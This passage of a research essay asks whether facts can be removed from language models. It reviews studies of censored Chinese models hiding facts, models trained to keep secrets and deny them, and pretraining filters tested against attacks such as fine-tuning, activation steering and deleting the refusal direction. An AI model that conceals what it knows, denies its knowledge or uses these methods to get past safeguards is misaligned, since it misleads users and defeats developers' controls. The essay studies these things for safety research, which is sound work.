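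| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| Activation steering | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| Refusal direction deleted | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8 | 0.8 | 97.8 | 0.8 |

The largest gain came from honesty fine-tuning, which raised the smaller model from 26.5% to 73.2%. Instructing the same model to be truthful changed little except its refusals, which doubled from 17.6% of answers to 35.4%. Anyone who had tried only that instruction might have concluded that the model lacked most of these facts.

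### Disrupting concealment

Examples in context seem to raise honesty mostly for reasons other than their truthfulness. When Casademunt and colleagues replaced the truthful answers to factual questions with random chat on other subjects, Qwen3-32B's honesty still rose notably. They think that a long conversation may weaken the censorship training, perhaps because that training mostly used single questions. The benefit peaked at 16 examples, however, and was smaller with 32.

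Fine-tuning the models on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers not designed to teach honesty, also made their answers more truthful. Any further training may therefore partly undo the censorship. Jain and colleagues similarly warned that fine-tuning on an unrelated task could accidentally remove a wrapper.

Disruption alone can't explain the gain, however. When the researchers kept the Alpaca questions but used answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, the gain disappeared. If any extra training were enough to break the censorship, the source of the answers shouldn't have mattered. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original answers may have nudged the models towards non-Chinese values. Training on honesty data also worked better than training on Alpaca. Adding random noise to the models' internal activity, a nearly pure form of disruption, did so little that the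 researchers left it out of their main results.

Dropping the chat format may work differently. The model gets a document in which an unbiased speaker is about to talk, and continues it with what such a speaker would probably say. The larger models often went on to write more examples of questions that a censored Chinese system would answer falsely, giving the false and true answers side by side. This fits the masking view very well, since a model can hardly produce both answers unless it has learned the facts and which of them to avoid.

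### Larger models

Casademunt and colleagues then tried two of the strongest techniques on three much larger models. These figures are again the percentage of reference facts stated over ten answers.

| Model | No technique | No chat format | Examples in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 | 80.5 | 67.2 |

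DeepSeek-R1 changed the most. Without any technique, it left almost half of the facts unmentioned and contradicted another quarter, but when given examples in context it contradicted 3.6%. Its written reasoning often referred to the wide range of factual questions the user had already asked, and this seems to have contributed to its answering the sensitive one.

On these figures, facts are no harder to recover from larger and more recent models. Casademunt and colleagues give two possible explanations. Chinese developers may have put little effort into making their censorship robust, or current models in general may be poor at resisting techniques for recovering facts. If the first explanation is right, we can infer little from these results about models whose developers tried harder.

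### Where the recovered facts came from

The argument for masking depends on one inference, that the facts must have been in the weights because the techniques can't have taught them to the models. It is sound to rule out teaching, since Casademunt and colleagues used no material about the censored subjects in their examples or fine-tuning data. The best fine-tuning data even came from Qwen3-32B, which is itself censored, so the models weren't learning the facts from an American model.

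The study doesn't rule out guessing. One of the reference facts is that videos of a 2019 clash in a Hong Kong metro station circulated widely on social media, which anyone could guess. A model with no information about Falun Gong could also guess that human rights groups accuse China of mistreating its members. The passage that replaces the chat format makes guessing easier because it states that the official answer is censored, which indicates how the true answer is likely to differ. Trying the same techniques on an otherwise identical model that was never trained on the facts would show how many of them a model can guess, but the study didn't include one.

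Still, guessing is unlikely to explain most of the results. Some of the facts, like the link between Charter 08 and Charter 77, are too specific to guess. Guessing should also produce more errors along with more correct facts, but the share of facts that Qwen3-32B contradicted fell from 22.2% to less than 10% under the four best techniques. Three of those four included no hint about China.

Dropping the chat format, adding examples, steering and deleting the refusal direction are very different interventions, yet each led Qwen3-32B to state about 85% of the facts. The obvious explanation is that they all uncovered roughly the same knowledge, and that 85% is near the limit of what the model holds or can express in ten answers. The published totals don't show whether each technique recovered the same facts. The smaller model's results range from 18% to 73%, so they show no sign of a common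 limit.

### Models that judge their own answers

A model that knows its answer is false might be able to identify it as false. Casademunt and colleagues showed each model its own earlier answers as though another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of the untruthful answers and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of answer, was 86.3%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4.1 mini. The smaller model scored 83.2%.

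Asking a model directly whether its last answer contained inaccuracies worked less well. Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy dropped to 75.3%. The smaller model did worse than chance, reporting errors after 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones. So a model's report of its own errors is poor evidence, even when the model judges the same text well if it is attributed to someone else.

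These results support masking less strongly than they first appear to. The models had to judge bias and evasion as well as accuracy, and a model could recognise the tone of an official statement even if it contained no information about what happened. Even a correct verdict shows only recognition, which is easier than recall.

Casademunt and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on statements about unrelated subjects. The probes reached 71.3% on the larger model's answers and 82.7% on the smaller one's. They take this as further evidence that the models represent the truth of what they censor. But the probes did little better than chance on TruthfulQA, a standard set of true and false answers to ordinary questions, so they may have been detecting something other than truth.

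Later work has produced much better probes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained theirs on more than 150,000 conversations, mostly ones in which a false statement conflicts with something earlier in the same conversation. They then asked six Chinese models the same 90 questions. On all but the smallest model, the probes ranked a randomly chosen false answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen truthful one at least 98% of the time. The researchers used only answers that a judge had rated almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful, which makes the task easier. They also found that larger Qwen3.5 models gave fewer political falsehoods.

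A more informative test would identify which answer the model represents as true. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts one from criminal investigation, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto used multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly to find a direction in its internal activity that separates right options from wrong ones, then used that direction to score the options of new questions.

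When eight models followed instructions to hide answers they knew, the correct option scored highest 70–87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, the figure was 28–40%, not far above the 25% expected by chance. It fell to about that level after unlearning. So the method can separate some hidden answers from missing ones, although a model could be trained to evade it. Dingeto tested it on general knowledge and hazardous science. It doesn't require building a twin, so it would be useful to try on questions about 1989.

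### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can also give a model a secret and test what reveals it, rather than study real censorship. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, did this with three kinds of model. One gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another followed coded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. The third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's gender.

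The advantage of this design is that the researchers know the model has learned the secret. The advice model did far better than the original model on questions whose answers depended on the user's gender, so it had clearly learned the gender and was using it. A second model guessed the secret more often when the researchers gave it readings from inside the model trained to hide it, while readings from the original model mostly didn't help. The original model is in effect a control that was never trained on the secret, which the study of censored models lacks.

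Some techniques had opposite results on the secret-keepers and the censored models. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed the secret more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and for gender, but on the censored Qwen models it did worse than using no technique. Putting many examples in the prompt had little effect on the secret-keepers but was among the best techniques for the censored models.

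The likely reason is that the two kinds of training teach concealment differently. Cywiński and colleagues trained each secret in a single round of fine-tuning, with only a few hundred relevant conversations for the word and the gender. A model trained that way may learn to conceal the secret only when it writes as the assistant. When Qwen3-32B wrote as the user, it usually went on to answer its own message, and the answer was still censored nearly every time.

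Artificial secrets can also be too easy to find. In an early version of the study, the researchers trained two kinds of model without mixing in ordinary chat. The secret left such strong traces in the models' internal activity that reading it out looked far more effective than it was. A technique that works on an artificial secret may therefore fail on real censorship, and vice versa.

### What stayed hidden

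Casademunt and colleagues did not choose their 90 questions to represent everything these models censor. When they scored the first 960 questions, a refusal earned 50 points out of 100 and a false answer close to 0, so questions the model answered falsely scored lowest. They preferred questions that the model sometimes answered falsely and sometimes truthfully to ones it always refused. That suits a study of honesty, but it also favours subjects on which the model had already shown some knowledge, so the recovery rates may not hold for questions that a model never answers.

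None of the techniques eliminated all false statements, so users can't take a franker answer from one of these models on trust. Qwen3-32B did best without the chat format, but 16.9% of its answers still contradicted at least one reference fact, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

After honesty fine-tuning, the smaller model never mentioned 6.6% of the facts and contradicted another 20.2% more often than it stated them, for a total of about 27%. A perfect score isn't a fair standard, since GPT-4.1 mini missed 2.2% of facts taken from its own answers, but that leaves most of the gap unexplained. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may be more heavily censored than Qwen3-32B or less capable. Smith and colleagues found that small models generally recall fewer facts, so some of the contradictions could be confabulations about events the model never properly learned.

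No failure to recover a fact can count against the masking view unless its supporters say how much effort should be enough. They can always say that a better technique would have worked, and the smaller model's jump from 26.5% to 73.2% shows that they would sometimes be right. The effort needed with a never-trained twin would set the limit.

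## The view that facts kept out of training are gone

On the second view, a fact that no training document states is absent from the weights, and post-training can only hide what a model has already learned. A developer who wants a fact gone therefore has to act before pretraining. In the blog post *Deep Ignorance*, the research group EleutherAI gives the example of bomb-making. A model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses a request.

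Put that way, the view is close to a truism. It is uncertain whether a developer can find every statement of a fact in hundreds of millions of documents, and whether a capable model could infer the fact from what is left. It also matters how easily someone else can put the fact back.

### A word list and a classifier

The post summarises *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study that EleutherAI ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. To do this safely, they used a stand-in, WMDP-Bio, which is a public set of multiple-choice questions about virology and laboratory methods. Experts wrote the questions to be close to weapons work but harmless in themselves, and they also collected 24,453 research papers on the same subjects.

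The filter first checked each document against a word list. To build the list, the researchers had a language model go through 15,231 of those papers, extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, and then check each term again on its own. They dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training set. Searching for fixed words takes so little compute that this step added almost nothing to the total compute used.

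On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of the unwanted ones, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. In the second step, a classifier checked the flagged documents. The classifier was a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples. Most of the known examples were research papers, and the classifier might have learned to recognise their style instead of their subject, so the researchers had another model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles. Even using both steps throughout added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

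The researchers compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter used only the word list and deleted every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage, but in the final stage it deleted a flagged document only if the classifier flagged it too, which removed 4.96%.

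They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training text, so a filtered model is about as close as anyone has come at this size to an otherwise identical model that never trained on the facts. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25% in the first two columns.

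| Model | Biology, choosing from a list | Biology, options scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

For the middle column, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the options together. Both filters lowered these scores to about chance. Scores in the first column stay well above 25%, perhaps because some knowledge got through the filters, or only because the models had learned tricks for multiple-choice questions. The filters barely reduced general knowledge, although they also removed a good deal of harmless text.

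However, the filters had little knowledge to remove. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing in the middle column, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it reached 50% on the original version of the test. A model that is much better at biology might learn more from the text the filters left in.

### Teaching the topic back

The study's main claim is about tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to undo a suppression. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the biology papers themselves, in two passes. The training covered about 300 million tokens in close to 10,000 steps and took 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models improved but still ended noticeably worse than the unfiltered model.

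For comparison, the researchers had applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training safeguard scrambles a model's internal activity when a text concerns the forbidden subject. The model regained its old scores after a small part of the same fine-tuning.

The biology papers contain the answers, so fine-tuning on them taught the models the facts rather than recovering them. In a better test of whether the facts were gone, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with Wikipedia articles instead. The model with circuit breaking soon answered the biology questions again, though the new fine-tuning hadn't given it the answers, so circuit breaking had only masked them. The filtered models' scores didn't change.

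Another attack directly altered the models' internal activity, using changes tuned on 32 practice questions. It raised the filtered models' scores when they chose answers from a list, but not when the researchers scored each option separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack led the models to exploit the list format. This seems likely, because hidden knowledge should have raised scores on both tests.

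EleutherAI also concedes that 10,000 steps is not very much. Anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, but they may not have the text to train on. Creating the WMDP questions and document collections cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. EleutherAI therefore uses the word "resistance" rather than "robustness", and hopes that resistance will be enough against people who don't have the data.

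A single political fact has no such protection. One paragraph about 4 June 1989 contains what the filter removed, and Chang and colleagues found that ten exposures to a passage were enough for lasting gains. But anyone who can write that paragraph already knows the fact. For facts like this one, tamper resistance matters less than whether the model can give the fact to someone who doesn't know it.

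### Adding false documents

If keeping facts out of training protects a model, teaching it false ones might protect it better. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the text radically and kept bringing in high-school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the data for the final stage of pretraining.

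The researchers found no convincing improvement from adding the false documents over filtering alone. The documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real material later, but training on them often raised the filtered models' scores, which the researchers had expected to fall. They guess that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit weaknesses in the test. They also rewrote each paper separately, so the errors didn't form one coherent false account that a model could learn.

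A censor might have more success with a false story about one event than with a false version of virology, because the story is easier to keep consistent across thousands of documents. The experiment doesn't settle that, but it does show that a developer who floods a corpus with false text on a subject can end up with a model that does better on questions about it.

### A fact placed in front of the model

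A model can still use facts filtered out of its training data if they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on each question with and without its abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given it.

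Web search limits what filtering can achieve, although looking up a fact is not the same as recovering it from the model. A model trained on no text about the Tiananmen killings could still find an article on them, summarise it and answer questions about it, because filtering would not train it to refuse. A government that wants the subject never to come up would therefore also need post-training or an outside filter.

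Circuit breaking did stop the models from using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. Neither stopped a combined attack, in which the researchers fine-tuned a model on the papers and then gave it the abstract. The danger is smaller than it sounds when the information comes from a search tool, since a person could usually run the same search without the model. O'Brien and colleagues see a use for a model's ability to draw on text it is given. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could filter dangerous biology out of the training text and then give trusted scientists access to a separate library of it.

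Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. In other studies, filtering toxic language out of training text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model can be rude without precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact is exact and comes from a small share of the documents. If so, a developer could keep knowledge of an event out of a model much more easily than a general willingness to criticise governments.

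### Filtering by the word

Deleting whole documents is crude, because a long page on another subject may contain one sentence that matters. GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from the scraps quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while preserving biology, the most closely related subject.

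To get examples of medical and non-medical tokens, they first used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 features that respond to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, to cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just its last word. Running the autoencoder over an entire corpus would have taken too much computation, so they trained a small classifier to imitate its labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security.

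Rathi and Radford tried two ways of hiding the medical tokens. In the milder one, the model still read them but never trained on predicting them. In the stricter one, a blank placeholder took their place. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured their *loss* on medical text:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | the text before xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to xᵢ, the token that came next. The loss falls as the model gives these tokens higher probability.

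The largest model with placeholders predicted medical text so poorly that a model trained on unfiltered text could match it with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. The figure for document filtering was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure is probably rough, since it seems to come from extending a trend line to models smaller than any that were trained. Still, the gap between the two methods is wide, and both became more effective as the models got larger.

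The word-filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in other sciences held up. When asked ordinary health questions, they clearly made up some answers, and one wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model with placeholders refused about twice as many of the health questions in the test as the unfiltered one. They think it did better because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A developer can therefore combine filtering with refusal training to produce a model that declines to discuss a subject it knows almost nothing about.

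### Training against the topic

Documents that a filter would discard could instead serve as examples of what the model should *not* predict. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used them this way in *DETER*. They too chose medicine. They ranked the documents in a corpus of educational web pages by how medical they were and removed the top fifth of the text. This caught 99% of the medical documents in a test sample, but more than half of what it removed wasn't medical. A more balanced cutoff would have missed 15% of the medical documents.

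Pretraining then ran on the remaining text. Every 50 steps, the model took one step of training in reverse on the most heavily medical documents, which made it less likely to produce their wording. These reverse steps added about 2% to the training compute.

To test tamper resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a large archive of medical research, until it could predict its text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared their method with document filtering alone, word filtering, and RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on unwanted text towards a random pattern. They applied RMU to the document-filtered model after pretraining. The table shows how many million tokens of fine-tuning each model needed.

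| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Word filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER resisted recovery of the facts about 20 times as long as document filtering, and its advantage grew with model size. Adding unlearning to filtering barely improved on filtering alone. Rathi and Radford had a similar result in their own largest model, where RMU took less fine-tuning to undo than document filtering and one-thirteenth as much as filtering with placeholders.

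The timing of the reverse training matters a lot. When Glarou and Jaggi ran it on the same documents after pretraining, with a safeguard for general text, the 521-million-parameter model needed only 6% more fine-tuning than with filtering alone. When they spread it through pretraining, it raised the requirement more than thirteenfold. This fits the idea that a finished model is hard to change deeply, but the models were small and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each one only once.

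In an early comparison, how ignorant a model looked before fine-tuning was a poor guide to how long the ignorance lasted. A training program keeps a running record of recent changes to the weights and uses it to help determine the next one. Some models in the comparison used one record for both normal and reverse training, while others used a separate record for each. Before fine-tuning, the 224-million-parameter model with a shared record was about three times as far behind on medical text as the one with separate records, but it caught up after less fine-tuning. Most of its apparent ignorance disappeared within the first few steps.

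DETER also complicates the comparison with a twin, a model trained without the documents. Its reverse-trained models took more effort to retrain than the twin, but Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether these models hold less medical knowledge or only organise it in a way that slows relearning. Reverse training exposed them to the medical text, and their weights may have kept some trace of what they were adjusted to avoid.

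### Why filtering looks durable in one study and fragile in the other

These results seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtered models still lagged behind after about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. In the DETER experiments, a filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens, or two to three training steps.

The results differ mostly because the researchers measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the running text of medical papers. Most of the words in such a paper are ordinary English or standard scientific phrasing, which a filtered model already predicts well. Before any fine-tuning, the largest filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, so it gave the correct next token about 80% of the probability that the unfiltered model did. A little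 fine-tuning could close a gap that small by teaching the model the style of research papers, without teaching it much medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi's data suggest that the filtered model relearned the style of medical papers without regaining the knowledge to answer medical questions. They also measured the probability each model gave to correct answers to such questions. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on those answers was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning, and 1.54 higher once it had caught up on PubMed text. It had given each token of a correct answer about a quarter of the probability the unfiltered model gave it, and after fine-tuning it gave roughly a fifth. Its loss on general questions rose by only 0.09 over the same period, so damage from the fine-tuning can't be hiding a large gain in medical knowledge.

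Model size probably explains less of the difference. O'Brien and colleagues' models were about seven times as large as the biggest in Glarou and Jaggi's study and trained on far more text, so the unfiltered version knew more specialist facts that a filtered one would have to learn to match it. But among the models Glarou and Jaggi tested, larger filtered ones needed slightly less fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford also found that as models grow, undoing a filter takes less fine-tuning relative to pretraining.

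The breadth of the subject may also matter. Medicine is a huge field with a shared vocabulary, so almost any medical paper helps a model predict the text of another. The questions in WMDP-Bio are narrower, and a paper on one virus may do little to help a model answer a question about another.

For single facts, the question test is more relevant. Someone who wants to know what happened in Beijing in 1989 needs a correct answer, and a model that writes fluently in the style of a history book may not have one. But neither team removed a single fact and then tested for it. Both averaged over hundreds or thousands of questions, and an average near chance could hide a few facts that the model knows well because the filter missed them. Glarou and Jaggi cite earlier work in which a filtered model's loss on the unwanted subject fell quickly when even a few documents got past the filter.

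### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, provides a rougher test. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced the model in October 2026 and said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to hack. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company didn't want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

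Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security material mixed into the general text of a middle stage of training, and to reinforcement learning tasks that involved security. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained on all the data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. The full version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the released version on 81.0%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, on 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the security data therefore lowered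 the success rate by less than 10 points, compared with the full version's gain of 57 points over K3.

The effect is small partly because hacking is a skill. Much of it consists of reading code closely, planning and trying again after a failure, all of which a model learns from ordinary programming. Programming would not teach a model the date of a massacre. A filter that only slightly weakens a skill could therefore still keep out a fact, so the 81.0% figure is weak evidence against the view that filtered facts are gone.

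The filter was also applied only after K3 had been trained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so its weights already held whatever K3 had learned about security. The comparison therefore shows the effect of filtering only the later training, and a model trained on filtered text from the start might have known less about security.

The weights have been public since November, so anyone with enough computing power can try to restore the missing ability. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt. The most useful test would be to fine-tune the model on ordinary programming with no security content, as O'Brien and colleagues did with Wikipedia. If the score rose back towards 90.5%, that would suggest part of the skill was already in the weights, though the extra programming practice might also explain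 some of the gain.

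## The view that a capable model can work out what was left out

On the third view, traces of a fact remain in other documents even after every statement of it is deleted, and a strong enough model can combine them to work out the fact. A Soviet teenager did this on a small scale by drawing inferences from the coffins that came home from Afghanistan. A model trains on far more text than any person could read, so it has many more traces to combine.

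If this view is right, a filter can remove every statement of a fact from the pretraining text and still fail in its purpose. The resulting model meets the definition of removal because it was never trained on the fact, but users can still get the fact from it if the model infers it.

A model can work out an omitted fact in writing when someone asks a question, which lets a developer read the steps. It can also combine the evidence during training and later state only the conclusion. This is harder to catch because neither the training text nor the answer contains the reasoning.

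### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can make this kind of inference during training. They chose a fact and generated thousands of documents that depended on it but never stated it. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the documents and asked questions that the models could answer reliably only if they had worked out the fact. The prompts contained none of the documents, and the models could not reason in writing before answering.

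In one task, the hidden fact was the identity of "City 50337". The documents gave only its distance and direction from known cities at least 2,000 km away. One example put it 16,900 km from Sydney.

A few distances are enough to fix a point on the globe. The places 5,840 km from New York form a circle, and so do the places 9,710 km from Tokyo. The circles cross at two points, Paris and a spot in the Pacific far west of Central America. The Pacific spot is about 10,200 km from Sydney, so a third distance of 16,900 km from Sydney leaves only Paris.

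A person would work out the city using a map and all three distances together. GPT-3.5 was trained on the distances separately, with 5,045 examples for each of five cities, and the researchers added random errors so that it couldn't match them to figures it had memorised. Averaged over ten fine-tuned copies, it named the right city 56% of the time. It also gave the right local food a 57% probability when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, though no training example mentioned food.

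The five cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and their fame must have helped the model identify them. GPT-3.5's estimates of new distances were off by 283 km on average, slightly more than the distance from Paris to Brussels. A model that has narrowed the location down to that region will probably guess Paris first. But fame can't be the whole explanation, because the model could also pick the right city from a list of nearby capitals.

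### Four more puzzles

The other tasks had less to do with the real world.

| Task | Documents | Hidden fact | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but better than chance |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs, such as 19 and 6 | The rule, here "divide by 3 and round down" | Wrote out most of the simple rules, struggled with harder ones |
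| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two unnamed rules, mixed at random | Which two rules | Low accuracy, but better than chance |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right value 80% probability |

In the coin task, some models had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a few memorised examples wouldn't be enough. GPT-3.5 was bad at stating the bias outright, but copies trained on the 80% coin gave the answer 80% more probability than copies trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers could use this difference to sort 22 of 24 copies correctly.

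The models probably inferred the answer during fine-tuning, rather than memorising the documents and working it out only when asked. Treutlein and colleagues tested this by putting up to 200 of the documents in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been fine-tuned on them. It did worse than the fine-tuned model on every task, and essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. If GPT-3.5 couldn't infer the answer with the documents in its prompt, the fine-tuned model is unlikely to have done so by recalling them.

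The ability was unreliable, however. Results varied between runs and with the wording of the question. When GPT-3.5 had to apply one learned rule to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6%. The training data were also unusually helpful, since every document was a clue to one of the hidden facts. In a real corpus the clues lie among billions of irrelevant sentences, although the variety of the text might help. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would be dangerous.

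The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data fit this judgment. They scored near chance, which suggests that models of that size couldn't reconstruct much virology from the harmless biology the filter left in.

### Whether size helps

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. On three of them, it was no better at the training exercise itself, such as predicting the next coin flip, so it must have inferred more from roughly the same learning. But the two models may differ in more than size.

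*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tests a related skill, using facts from training to explain evidence in the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, with no examples of the chatbots talking. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one of these patterns, and asked the model for its name.

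After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% with no replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none. Imran and colleagues conjecture that the difference between the two models comes from size. They also cite earlier studies in which models drew a conclusion from a single fact stated in training. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. But models had trouble chaining several facts together, which they would usually need to do with scattered traces.

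These results suggest that the ability grows with size, but a comparison of two commercial models is weak evidence. A better test would be to run the same puzzles on a single family of models at many sizes. The models in these studies are much less capable than those of late 2026, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models can infer.

### What no model can infer

No model, however capable, can get more out of its training text than the text contains. Let F be the missing fact, which could take any of several values, and let D be all the text used to train the model after filtering, including the text used in post-training. The mutual information between them is

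I(F; D) = H(F) − H(F | D)

Here H(F) is the uncertainty about the fact before reading the text, measured in bits, and H(F | D) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. One bit of information halves a list of equally likely answers.

If I(F; D) = 0, every answer is exactly as likely after reading the text as it was before. The best a model can do is to name whichever answer was likeliest at the start, and with k equally likely answers it will be right one time in k. Training can't improve on this, because the fact can affect the weights only through the text, and can affect the answer only through the weights. Information theory's data processing inequality then gives

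I(F; answer) ≤ I(F; D)

as long as the prompt contains no hint.

In most real cases, the remaining text narrows down the missing fact but doesn't determine it. Suppose the text shows that a massacre took place in June of a certain year but gives no reason to prefer any day. A reader who knew only the year would have 365 possible dates, or 8.5 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the month reduces this to 30 dates, or 4.9 bits, so the text has supplied 3.6 bits. Even a perfect reasoner would have only a one in 30 chance of naming the right day.

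How much information survives depends mainly on how many consequences the fact had. For example, a country of 10 million people whose population normally grows by 1.5% a year should have about 10.8 million after five years. If there is a famine in that time and the next census counts 9.6 million, about 1.2 million people died early, were never born or left the country. Later censuses will show a shortage of people born in those years, and grain records and memoirs may help rule out war or emigration. To hide the famine from a capable model, a developer would have to delete much of the country's demographic data as well as every article about hunger.

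However, if a filter catches every document that mentions the role of the official who ordered the grain seizures, the model can infer that somebody gave the order but not who did. The official could have had almost any name, and the census figures would have been the same.

The same limit applies to City 50337. GPT-3.5 could answer "Paris" because its pretraining data covered Paris, and the documents only had to link a new label to that city. If a developer had cleared the corpus of the word "Paris" and everything derived from it, the model might have inferred that a large city lies on the Seine in northern France, but it couldn't have produced the name.

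Documents that are harmless separately can also reveal a suppressed fact when combined. One might mention that a prisoner was in the same camp as his brother, and another that the brother was in a camp near Perm. Neither document alone places the prisoner near Perm. The parity task worked the same way: a single sum of hidden values usually left each value unknown, but many sums together determined them all. A filter that judges each document separately will let both documents about the brothers through.

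### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a certain date, which leaves out every later fact. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which surveys this work, notes that they have to train such models from scratch because telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1913 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge.

Inferring missing facts is harder for a model trained only on text from before 1914 than for one trained on a corpus filtered today. The older text describes the causes of the First World War but none of its consequences, while the filtered corpus still contains the consequences of whatever the filter deleted. Predicting an event is usually much harder than inferring it from what happened afterwards.

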